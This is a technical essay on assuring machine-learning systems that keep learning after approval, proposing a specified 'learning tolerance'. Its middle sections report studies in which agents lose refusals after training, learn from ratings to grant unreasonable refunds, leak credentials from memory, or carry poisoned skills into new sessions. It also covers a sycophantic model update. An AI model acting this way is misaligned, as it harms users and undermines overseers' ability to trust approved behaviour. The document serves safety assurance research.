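# Verification and Validation of Systems That Keep Learning: Specifying and Assuring a Tolerance for Change

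## Verification, validation and systems that keep learning

Engineers use verification and validation to decide whether a system is fit for use. Verification means checking that the system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in the setting where they use it. In aviation, medicine and other fields where a failure can kill, most of this work happens before a product enters service, and the approval stands as long as nobody alters the product. This arrangement suits machine-learning systems badly if they keep learning after approval. Their behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer, so within months an engineer may be responsible for a system that differs considerably from the one they tested.

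### Two checks that can disagree

The Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), an online reference work, collects the standard definitions. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* defines verification as confirming by objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements. For validation, according to SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, the evidence must show that the system can accomplish its intended use in its intended operational environment. Engineers say that verification shows they built the system right and validation shows they built the right system. Both use much the same techniques, which Faisandier and Adcock's *System Validation* lists as test, analysis, inspection, demonstration and simulation. They differ in what the engineer compares the result with.

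Verification is easier to define than validation because it compares measured properties with a written text. SERC's *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) contrasts this with validation, which has to deal with abstract and forward-looking claims, including claims about what stakeholders prefer. The requirements may also omit something, and a system may then pass every verification check and still fail its users, as IEEE points out in *System Verification And Validation*.

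*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) describes an experiment that illustrates how this happens. The researchers tested three large language models (programs that learn from text and answer in text): GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Given a full written description of a patient's case, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.7%, 99.2% and 90.8% of trials, respectively. All three would pass a hypothetical specification that required 90%. Then 1,298 people in the UK each worked through one or two of the same ten cases, as though they had developed the symptoms at home. Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Those in the control group, who used a search engine or any other method they would normally use, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

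Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of what the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Neither exam-style medical questions nor simulated patients played by another language model predicted the failure. These models are old, and newer ones may do better with real users. The experiment is also less clear-cut than the figures for naming conditions suggest. When the models worked alone, they chose the right course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, only 56.3% of the time, so a specification that covered this choice might have made them fail verification. Still, both measurements used the same models, with no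 learning in between, and the imagined specification had left out the user.

### What a one-time test takes for granted

Suppose testers run version *v* of a system on *n* cases and count the errors. The count gives an estimate of err(*v*, *D*), the probability that version *v* gives a wrong answer on a case drawn from *D*, the mix of cases and conditions that the system will meet in service. The uncertainty in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* and is about 3% for 1,000 cases. *Continual Learning in Practice* (Diethe, Borchert and colleagues, 2019) gives the same figure for sampling from a stream of data. That margin covers only the chance variation in which cases are drawn. Four assumptions have to hold before anyone can use the estimate as a guide to next year's error rate.

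The system must stay fixed, so that the one in service next year is still version *v*. Safety assurance in civil aviation rests on the idea that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before a system operates, as Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) explain in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

To count errors, testers also need a source of correct answers, which software testers call an oracle. Pullum's *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* cites a survey in which engineers listed the lack of an oracle among the main difficulties of machine learning. One reason for the lack is that a learned component doesn't have the usual written functional specification. Its training examples serve as the specification, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*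 (2025) concludes that this specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

The test set must be representative, meaning that the *n* cases must be a fair sample of *D*. A large test set can still be unrepresentative, and Pullum adds that there are no strong guarantees about when a data set is large enough. The problem is most serious for novelty detectors, which raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Engineers test them on novelties they already know about, but the National Academies observe that nobody can check before deployment whether those resemble the novelties still to come.

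Finally, conditions must be stable, so that *D* is the same next year as it is today. This concern predates machine learning. Faisandier and Adcock warn that, in any kind of system, a compliant result can become non-compliant when the environment changes. Diethe and colleagues point out that most models are nonetheless deployed on the assumption that the world will not change.

The assumptions that the correct answers are known and that the test set is representative are doubtful for any machine-learning component, even one that never changes again. The other two assumptions, that the artefact is fixed and that conditions are stable, may hold on the day of the test and fail later, even if the testing was sound.

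### Four ways behaviour can shift after approval

In online learning, the deployed system changes itself during operation, with no separate release step. Flight control is a long-standing example. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues discuss controllers with learning algorithms that would maintain an aircraft's performance, or recover the aircraft, in unknown or changing conditions. Such a controller collects data, analyses them, adjusts its own parameters and measures how well the adjustment worked. A controller that looks up its settings in a table by airspeed and temperature is not learning in this sense, even if its behaviour varies a lot, because engineers worked out every entry beforehand.

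Online learning breaks the assumption that the system is fixed, and it also makes a representative test set harder to build. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that nobody can predict an adaptive system's performance without knowing its learning history. Such a test set would therefore have to sample histories, meaning ordered sequences of flights, faults and weather, and there are vastly more of those than single inputs. Correct answers are also scarce in operation, so the feedback loop may fit sensor noise instead of the aircraft's real dynamics without anyone marking the adjustment as a mistake.

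In periodic retraining, a team trains a new version offline and releases it to replace the old one. Diethe and colleagues, then at Amazon, describe an architecture for doing this with little human attention. Software monitors the incoming data, triggers retraining, and stores earlier models so that the operator can go back to one of them. The National Academies treat such a loop as a requirement for safety-critical systems in "open worlds", where new kinds of vehicle or disease will turn up. A new kind of vehicle requires new verification data as well as new training data. With periodic retraining, the artefact is therefore fixed only between releases, and the old test set may stop being representative at the same time as the artefact changes.

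Periodic retraining includes a release step and online learning does not, and most methods for testing a changing system depend on whether that step exists. Between the end of training and the release, the candidate is a frozen version, meaning its learned state stays fixed. Testers can examine it for as long as they like, compare it with the approved version and reject it. An online learner has no such pause. Testers can copy its state and test the copy, but the result holds only for that version, while the system on the aircraft keeps learning. The distinction does not depend on how often the system changes. A service that retrains every hour and releases each version through an automatic check is still doing periodic retraining, and a controller that adjusts itself once a flight is still learning online. The aviation terms in Wilkinson and colleagues, "fully adaptive" for continuous change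 in operation and "partially adaptive" for change at intervals, divide systems by frequency and so do not match this distinction. A technical specification from ISO, the international standards body, on risk in medical devices that use machine learning comes closer. It distinguishes models that may require retraining after a period of use from models that may learn continuously from patient data.

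A system's behaviour can change even when its model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not. A developer may rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives with every request, or the system may store notes from earlier sessions and read them back in later ones. Two hospitals running identical weights may therefore get different behaviour, and a version record that tracks only the weights will show no change at either. An engineer can test a prompt edit before releasing it, but notes that the system writes for itself during use have no release step, so they amount to online learning.

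IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical-device regulators, lists two risks relevant to changes of this sort. One is a mismatch between a model's reference data and current medical standards. The other is a loss of performance after a third party changes its general-purpose model inside the device. The supplier may have routinely retrained the model and released it properly, but the device maker, who changed nothing in the product, may have had no chance to test the change.

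Drift is change over time in the data or conditions that a system meets. It can make a model perform much worse even if the model itself has not changed. The National Academies explain that statistical learning tends to improve accuracy on common cases by sacrificing accuracy on rare ones. Suppose a medical scanner errs on 2% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 5% of the total, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%. If their share rises to 30%, the overall error rate rises to 7.4%, even though the model's weights and its accuracy on each type of case stay the same.

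Drift first breaks the assumption that conditions are stable, so an old test set stops being representative. The correct answers can also change when medical standards do. Users can change too. IMDRF lists over-reliance on a device and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge among risks that may develop over time and go unnoticed during testing or early use.

| Kind of change | What changes | When testers can examine a frozen version | Assumptions that fail |
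|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | The system's own parameters, during operation | Only by copying the state of a running system | Fixed artefact; representative test set; often known answers |
| Periodic retraining | The whole learned version, at each release | Before every release | Fixed artefact, in steps; representative test set when new kinds of case arrive |
| Memory or prompts, with fixed weights | Instructions or stored notes | Before release if an engineer makes the change; otherwise only by copying | Fixed artefact, though the weights show no change |
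| Drift | The data, the users or the setting | At any time, but old test data may mislead | Stable conditions; then representative test set; sometimes known answers |

### A tolerance in place of fixed behaviour

One response is to forbid learning after approval. That rules out three of the four rows but does not prevent drift, so a frozen system can still get worse as conditions change. The alternative is to set a learning tolerance in advance, which is a stated limit on how far a system's behaviour may change through learning before its approval lapses. "Learning tolerance" is a working name and does not appear to be an established term; engineers, statisticians and regulators each have their own vocabulary for parts of the idea. One of the closest established wordings is in a National Academies research goal, which is to train a component so that its risk, the product of harm and probability,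 stays below a "desired risk tolerance" across a range of possible mixes of scenarios. That goal limits a component's risk, whereas a learning tolerance limits how far later versions may differ from the approved reference version.

Such a limit can apply to behaviour, to parameters, or to the procedure a team or system uses to make updates. A limit on behaviour might require that no update raise the error rate on emergency cases by more than one percentage point over the reference version. This is close to what users care about, but it is only as reliable as the test used to check it, because err(*v*, *D*) is an estimate.

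A parameter limit keeps the weights, or other numbers the system adjusts, within a stated range. Software can check the limit at every learning step, so it suits a system that never pauses for a release. But the limit gives little assurance unless someone has shown that the system behaves acceptably everywhere in that range, and it does not cover changes to prompts or stored notes.

A limit on procedure governs which data may enter training, how often a new version may appear, which tests it must pass and when the operator must go back to an earlier one. Diethe and colleagues propose something similar, called "progression testing". It is modelled on regression testing, in which programmers rerun old tests to check that new code has broken nothing, but here a team reruns its tests because the data have changed, even if the code has not. A sound procedure can still produce a bad version, so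 the value of this kind of limit depends on how good the prescribed tests are.

Drift can occur without exceeding any of these limits. If the patients change, the reference version and its successor may get worse together, and comparing them will then show no difference.

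## How continued learning defeats a one-time test

Learning can make a system worse even without drift in the outside world. For this reason, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe learning as "internal drift" in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, and they want the US military to re-test such systems periodically. They give no measurements of the effect, which come mostly from experiments since 2025 on agents, language models that can take actions such as running code, sending email or clicking through web pages.

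### Forgetting

A neural network keeps all its skills in the same weights, so training it for a new task can damage an old one. Write θ for the weights, L_new for the error on the new task and L_old for the error on an old one. A training step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers L_new fastest, with η setting the length of the step:

θ′ = θ − η∇L_new(θ)

To a first approximation, L_old then changes by −η∇L_old(θ)·∇L_new(θ). If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the old skill improves too. If they oppose each other, the old error rises, and training won't correct this unless it also includes examples of the old task. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and tests of the new skill cannot reveal it. One remedy is to keep the weights inside a certified region, where the old behaviour is proven to survive.

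In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SEAgent before and after it trained on tasks it set for itself. SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and chooses its training tasks based on its recent failures. On RiOSWorld, a set of risky computer tasks, the share of tasks in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. On phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The trained agent carried out some harmful instructions that the original had explicitly refused. In tasks involving CAPTCHAs, however, unsafe completions fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

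Shao and colleagues call this a catastrophic forgetting of risk awareness. Their experiment can't distinguish an agent that no longer recognises a phishing site from one that recognises it and carries on because training rewarded finishing the task. Either way, the results of the approval test would no longer describe how the agent behaves.

### Safety loss from harmless training

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, usually late in training. Further training can weaken those refusals even when it is unrelated to dangerous requests. Absolute-Zero, another system that Shao and colleagues examined, is a clear example because it uses no outside data. A single model writes coding problems and tries to solve them, a Python interpreter checks the answers, and the model learns from the results.

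The researchers tested four models before and after this process. On 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the share of safe responses fell in all four models, by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. A fall of 4.5 points on 400 requests could be chance, but on SALAD-Bench, which has about 21,000 requests, the falls were 5.7 to 9.4 points, far too large to be sampling error. The researchers also gave 160 requests for malicious software to the two models that were specialised for coding. Refusals fell from 50 to 1 in one model and from 52 to 8 in the other.

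None of these models was very safe to begin with, so the results are weak evidence of how much safety a well-protected model would lose. When the researchers repeated the training on two of the models and tested them every ten steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually, not in a single step. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses on HarmBench from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

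### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs affect the data from which it later learns. Diethe and colleagues warn of hidden loops, in which one model's outputs become inputs to other systems that may also use machine learning, but they don't give a measured case. In Absolute-Zero, the loop is explicit, since the model trains on problems it wrote itself. But there was no comparison model trained for as long on problems written by people, so the results can't show whether the loop caused the loss of safety or any coding practice would have done so.

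Shao and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a simulated customer-service agent. They fixed the model's weights but let the agent store past cases with customers' ratings and consult similar ones when a new request arrived. Every ten rounds they gave it ten test queries. Its behaviour held steady until round 60 and then abruptly became much worse, so a tester who examined it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It inferred that refunds earn high ratings and acted accordingly from then on.

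That is one scenario with ten queries per test. In a larger experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases with ready-made memories, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback in the past, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the memories, no model did so. Because the researchers supplied the memories, the figure measures how readily a model follows a bad lesson, not how often an agent would learn one unaided.

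Evidence from real deployments is more often anecdotal than quantitative. Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius (2019), in *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems*, cite Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations with Twitter users, and Microsoft shut it down a day after launch because of its obscene and inflammatory tweets.

### Entanglement

Two components are entangled if changing one affects how well the other works. Santhanam and colleagues repeat a slogan Sculley and colleagues coined for machine-learning components, "Change Anything - Changes Everything". Even an improvement can do harm. Diethe and colleagues point out that downstream systems may be calibrated to a model's faults, which can make it too risky to replace a model known to be mediocre.

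Suppose a hospital's software alerts a doctor when a model puts a patient's risk above 0.8. The old model gives patients whose true risk is 0.7 a score of 0.85, and a retrained version gives them 0.7. The retrained version is more accurate by any test of the model alone, but the software stops alerting doctors about these patients.

That example is invented, but Shao and colleagues measured something similar with AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise calls to a language model. They started it with a single call that wrote an answer and ran it for 20 rounds on ordinary coding problems. The best arrangement it found made three attempts, then asked the model to combine them or choose among them. Although this change seems harmless and left the model's weights untouched, refusals of requests for malicious software fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of those requests that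 succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The final step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request was sometimes the most harmful. A rough calculation suggests this could explain most of the rise. If each of three independent attempts succeeds with probability 0.544, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.456³, or about 90%. Attempts by the same model are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. A tester who checked each call separately would find no difference between the old system and the new one.

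### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's explanation of its best-known failed update involves both entanglement and user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released a sycophantic new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

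OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company makes such updates. It fine-tunes the model on good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In simplified form, it is R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k r_k, where each r is a signal and each w its weight. Adding a signal reduces the relative influence of the others, even if their weights stay the same.

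In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes meant to better use memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially believed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

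OpenAI had tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

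No release test measured sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against that document. Verification therefore failed to cover an existing requirement. The A/B test, which came closest to validation, favoured the faulty model because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people liked the sycophantic ones.

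By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to act, based on early usage and user feedback. That night it edited the model's prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it retrained the model periodically and still had an earlier version.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to:

- treat faults of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good;
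- add tests for sycophancy;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, written within days of the rollback. The company published no sycophancy scores for the two versions, so the failure is well documented but its size is unknown.

### Agents that learn from memory

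An agent that saves notes as it works has no release step at which to run such tests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on a large model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, fix software bugs over three rounds and summarise the strategies that worked. They then gave the same model the 160 requests for malicious software, with and without those strategies in its prompt. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions reduced that share to 13.1%.

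Why would notes about fixing bugs have this effect? Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked for the reason. They had agents collect experience solely from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated households, and then gave them harmful ones. Unsafe behaviour increased in all seven models they tried, on all three of their benchmarks. To rule out the possibility that a longer prompt simply distracts a model, they also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, the percentage of harmful tasks that succeeded was:

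| Model | Before learning | With memories of harmless tasks | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore mattered much more than their length. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the content of successful experience, which records how to get things done but rarely when to stop. When they added memories of refusals, the agents became safer but also began to refuse harmless requests.

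Some of the increase comes from memories correcting the agent's formatting mistakes rather than making it less cautious. The researchers identified the main cause of each case they reviewed in which memories had turned a safe result into an unsafe one. In the household tasks, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, arose because the memories had fixed the format of the agent's output. Formatting mistakes were the only reason the agent had previously failed to carry out the harmful task. The danger to the user is the same either way, but anyone who attributes the whole increase to eroded safety training will overstate that erosion and wrongly expect more safety training to reverse the whole increase.

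### Separating learning from chance and drift

Tracking an agent's failures over time is a poor way to measure the effect of its learning. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, covering the months before its collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information increased as an email agent with memory worked through the emails, but they also increased for an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

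The researchers therefore held the test fixed. They saved copies of an agent's memory after different numbers of interactions, gave the agent the same 40 queries with each copy, and prevented it from storing anything during the test. They also gave these queries to an agent without memory. For a query x and a memory built from ℓ interactions, U(x, ℓ) is 1 if the agent with memory commits a violation, the agent without memory does not, and the unsafe content can be traced to something retrieved from memory. Otherwise it is 0. The measured rate q(ℓ) is the average of U(x, ℓ) over the queries.

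For most of the eight memory designs, q(ℓ) rose as memory grew. Designs that searched their whole history reached roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in two invented offices (a medical practice and a university registry). A design that favoured recent items stayed between about 0.1 and 0.2. Shuffling the order of past interactions left the upward trend largely in place, so the trend came mostly from the accumulated content rather than its order. These rates are higher than a real office would see, because the researchers chose queries that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. The measure also ignores any violations that memory prevented.

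Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran a second experiment whose result seems to conflict with the length control of Zhao and colleagues. They padded the memories of software-development agents with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated, harmless work, and the agents became more likely to expose passwords and other credentials. The researchers suggest that a long memory dilutes attention to safety instructions, and that routine talk of configuration files makes credentials seem ordinary. Length may therefore matter once a memory is long enough. But the experiment used only 20 test tasks, so GPT-5.4's failure rates of 0.10 on one platform and 0.30 on another correspond to two and six failures.

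*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) objects that Shao and colleagues compared overall safety before and after learning without showing that particular failures came from learning rather than chance. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so some failures would occur even without learning. The *SEABench* experiment uses two copies of a personal assistant that works with a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. Only one copy may revise its instructions, memory or tools in response to ordinary tasks and feedback. The researchers then switch learning off and give both copies the same later tasks.

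Their headline result is that the copy changed by learning failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged copy failed none. The zero results from the method, because the researchers started from tests the unchanged copy had passed, then repeatedly rewrote them to find versions that it would pass and the changed copy would fail. Across all 3,435 versions they tried, the changed copy failed 1,105 times (about 32%) and the unchanged copy 833 times (about 24%). Only the changed copy failed in 514 of these pairs and only the unchanged copy in 242, an imbalance that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The eight-point difference in failure rates is a much better guide to the effect of learning than 316 against zero, but it also comes from a deliberate search for failures and so does not estimate everyday risk.

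In the 720 selected tests, the copy that had learned also completed more tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%, so a team that measured only usefulness would have approved it. Failures were most common when the agent could change its tools, at 55.8% of tests. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Shao and colleagues had already found unsafe behaviour with self-made tools, at an average rate of 65.5% across eight models. But they did not compare these agents with ones that wrote fresh code for each task, so their figure doesn't isolate the effect of reusing a tool.

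### Poisoning

Unlike the cases so far, poisoning involves someone trying to corrupt the learner by deliberately planting material for it to learn from. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoning in agents that save successful procedures as reusable "skills". The assumed attacker could submit some tasks but could not see or edit the saved skills. Each of 25 test episodes had nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers erased everything between tasks except the skills, so only the skills could carry earlier harm into the final session. They checked beforehand that an agent without saved skills handled the harmless tasks safely.

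All 21 tested combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into a new session. With one agent, OpenClaw, harm appeared in 21.3% of the final tasks, even though the user had asked for nothing improper. Checking skills when the agent saved them and again when it retrieved them cut this to 4.0%. The four agents all ran on the same underlying model, so other models may be more or less susceptible.

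Half of the tasks the agent learns from in this experiment are malicious, and each of those aims at an outright harmful result. A subtler attacker could keep each step small enough to pass inspection. Suppose a team rejects any update that raises the error rate by more than one percentage point over the previous version. Twenty updates that each add 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would add 18 points. The gradual decline in Absolute-Zero shows that small losses can accumulate even without an attacker. But none of these experiments tests an attacker who works this way, so how well gradual poisoning would work against a real learning system is unknown.

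## How to specify a tolerance for learning

A team that allows each update to lose up to one point from the previous version can approve twenty small losses in a row. If the team instead measures losses from the approved version, with the same limit, it rejects the second update, when the total loss reaches 1.8 points. A learning tolerance therefore starts from a fixed reference version. It also has to state the protected properties, a floor or margin for each, the conditions covered, a time horizon, the permitted probability of a breach and the response if one occurs.

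### The formula

Most of these parts have a place in a notation that Sheldon and Mili (2004), in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, devised for recording verification results. They write a result as

P(S ≥ R | A) = p

where S is the system, R the specification that engineers compare it with, A the assumptions behind the check, and p the probability that the claim is true. The sign ≥ stands for the kind of claim, usually that S is correct with respect to R. A proof gives p = 1, at least in principle, and testing gives something lower. Both depend on A. Testing, for example, assumes that the test environment is at least as demanding as the one in service.

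Sheldon and Mili left learning systems for later work. To cover them, S has to become a sequence of versions, and R has to include a comparison with the reference version. Let

- v₀ be the reference version and v_t the version in service at time t;
- D_t be the mix of cases at time t;
- mᵢ(v, D) be the score of version v on protected property i over the mix D, where higher is better;
- fᵢ be the fixed floor for that property, and δᵢ the margin by which the score may fall below that of the reference version;
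- C be the conditions covered, T the time horizon and α the permitted probability of a breach.

The tolerance is then

P( mᵢ(v_t, D_t) ≥ max{fᵢ, mᵢ(v₀, D_t) − δᵢ} for every i and every t ≤ T | C ) ≥ 1 − α

If conditions stay within C, every protected property must stay at or above both of its limits until time T, with a probability of at least 1 − α. A separate rule specifies what the operator does after a breach.

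C has to cover the data the system learns from as well as the cases it handles. According to *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, earlier formal research on certain families of neural networks suggested that learning data significantly affect behaviour. A tolerance that assumed nothing about those data would have to hold even if an attacker chose them.

### A medical classifier

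Suppose several hospitals use a classifier that flags chest X-rays showing signs of pneumonia, and its maker retrains it every month. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia whose X-rays it flags. Its specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia whose X-rays it does not flag. The values below are illustrative and are not meant for clinical use.

| Part | Illustrative value |
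|---|---|
| Reference version | The approved version, with sensitivity 0.92, specificity 0.85, and sensitivity 0.89 for patients over 75 |
| Limits on sensitivity | Floor 0.90; margin 0.02 |
| Limits on specificity | Floor 0.82; margin 0.03 |
| Limits on sensitivity for patients over 75 | Floor 0.86; margin 0.03 |
| Conditions covered | Adults in three named emergency departments; the X-ray machines in use at approval; pneumonia in 5–15% of patients; training only on diagnoses that a doctor has confirmed |
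| Time horizon | 12 months |
| Permitted probability of a breach | 5% for all limits together over the whole period |
| Response | Broken margin: restore the reference version within 24 hours. Floor that the reference version would also break: withdraw the classifier. Conditions not covered: stop learning and reassess |

Among 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have pneumonia, the reference version misses 80 cases and a version at the sensitivity floor misses 100. A loss of only two percentage points therefore raises the number of missed cases by a quarter. At the specificity floor, false alarms rise from 1,350 to 1,620. Whoever approves the tolerance should see these patient counts as well as the percentages.

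Patients over 75 need their own sensitivity floor because an average can hide a decline in their group. Suppose they make up a fifth of the patients with pneumonia. If sensitivity falls from 0.89 to 0.79 for them and stays the same for everyone else, overall sensitivity falls only from 0.92 to 0.90.

On the day of approval, the floor and the margin set the same limit on sensitivity, 0.90. The two limits differ once the patients or X-rays change. If the X-rays become harder to read, the reference version might score 0.88 and the current version 0.89. The current version is below the floor, but learning has helped, and restoring the reference version would lower sensitivity further. If the X-rays become easier to read, the reference version might score 0.96 and the current version 0.92. The current version is above the floor, but learning has reduced sensitivity by 0.04, and the maker should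 restore the reference version.

The maker can find the reference version's score by running it silently on the same X-rays. This doesn't work for a flight controller, because its outputs change what the aircraft does next, so nobody can observe how the reference version would have handled the same flight. Engineers have to compare the versions in simulation or rely on fixed floors alone.

The permitted 5% is the probability that the classifier's true performance falls below at least one limit at some point in the year, not the share of patients who may be harmed. The maker has to divide it across both the twelve monthly updates and the three protected properties. Sheldon and Mili show how to combine results for two specifications by multiplying their probabilities, assuming the two are statistically independent. On that assumption, if each of the three properties had a 98% chance of meeting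 its limit all year, the chance that all three did would be 0.98³, or 94.1%. But sensitivity and specificity are not independent, because flagging patients more readily raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Adding the three 2% risks shows that the chance is at least 94%, without assuming independence. Neither calculation reaches the required 95%.

### Improving at every update, or only staying safe

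*Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* (Mili, Jiang and colleagues, 2004) proposed a formal framework for reasoning about online learners and presented preliminary results on neural networks. Ali Mili also co-wrote the notation above. Extending that notation to a sequence of versions gives two different conditions that learning might have to meet.

Learning is monotonic, in a strict sense, if no update makes the system get a case wrong that it previously got right. If K(v) is the set of cases that version v gets right, this means K(vₙ) ⊆ K(vₙ₊₁) for every update n. Learning is safe, with respect to a stated safety property, if every version has that property. Sheldon and Mili treat safety in ordinary programs similarly, as correctness with respect to a safety property, which is typically a minimum that a program should meet even if it is otherwise incorrect.

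If the safety property is a list of cases that the system must get right, a monotonic learner that starts safe stays safe. A learner can also stay safe without being monotonic. For example, the classifier's sensitivity could rise to 0.97 and then fall back to 0.90 without going below its required minimum.

Strict monotonicity would, however, rule out many good updates. Suppose the reference version flags 920 of 1,000 patients with pneumonia and a retrained version flags 940, catching 35 patients that the reference version missed but missing 15 that it caught. The new version is better for patients as a group, but the 15 new misses, known as negative flips, violate the condition. Because neural networks forget, some negative flips are likely even in a good update. The strict condition therefore suits a short list of cases that must never fail better than it suits everything a classifier does.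 A weaker condition, that average performance must never fall, would accept the new version but would not protect the 15 patients.

Sheldon and Mili also distinguish correctness from "recoverability preservation", which allows a program to be in error as long as it can still recover. After a breach, the maker cannot restore the reference version within 24 hours if an update has changed the patient records to a format that version cannot read. The ability to restore the reference version should therefore be a protected property too.

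### Limits that depend on circumstances

The classifier's floors are the same all year, but limits that vary are common in self-adaptive software, which rearranges itself while it runs. *Towards Practical Runtime Verification and Validation of Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Tamura, Villegas and colleagues, 2013) defines a system's viability zone as the set of states in which it satisfies its requirements and desired properties. Engineers describe the zone by choosing relevant variables, such as speed or load, and stating what values they should have.

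Tamura and colleagues give the example of an online shop that runs on rented cloud computers. Its contract sets three levels of capacity: normal, medium for when special offers appear on social networks, and high for peaks such as Black Friday. Monitors track how many purchase orders the shop processes per unit of time, how popular the offers are, and the shopping season. A second zone limits the time the shop may take to reconfigure itself. If every goal must hold at once, the overall zone is the overlap of the separate zones, which may be small or empty. Tamura and colleagues list trade-offs among zones as a problem for further research.

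A viability zone for the classifier could allow more false alarms during a flu epidemic than in summer, which a single fixed floor cannot do. But a zone only describes acceptable states and doesn't, by itself, include a reference version, a time horizon or a permitted probability of a breach. It also works best with variables that can be measured promptly. The shop can count its orders as they arrive, whereas a hospital may learn only weeks later that a patient had pneumonia.

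Zones may also change while the system runs. In the shop example, a renegotiated contract adds limits on response time, with premium customers waiting at most 90% as long as regular ones. A learning system that can change its own zone can make any behaviour acceptable, so only the people who granted the approval should be able to change a limit.

A system is either inside its viability zone or outside it, but some requirements can be partly met. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2010) offers a language for writing such requirements. Engineers start from ordinary requirements, which state what the system SHALL do, and decide which of them must always hold. They can loosen the others with phrases such as AS MANY AS POSSIBLE or AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO. For each loosened requirement, they record what matters in the environment, what the sensors can observe, how the two are related and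 which other requirements the change affects.

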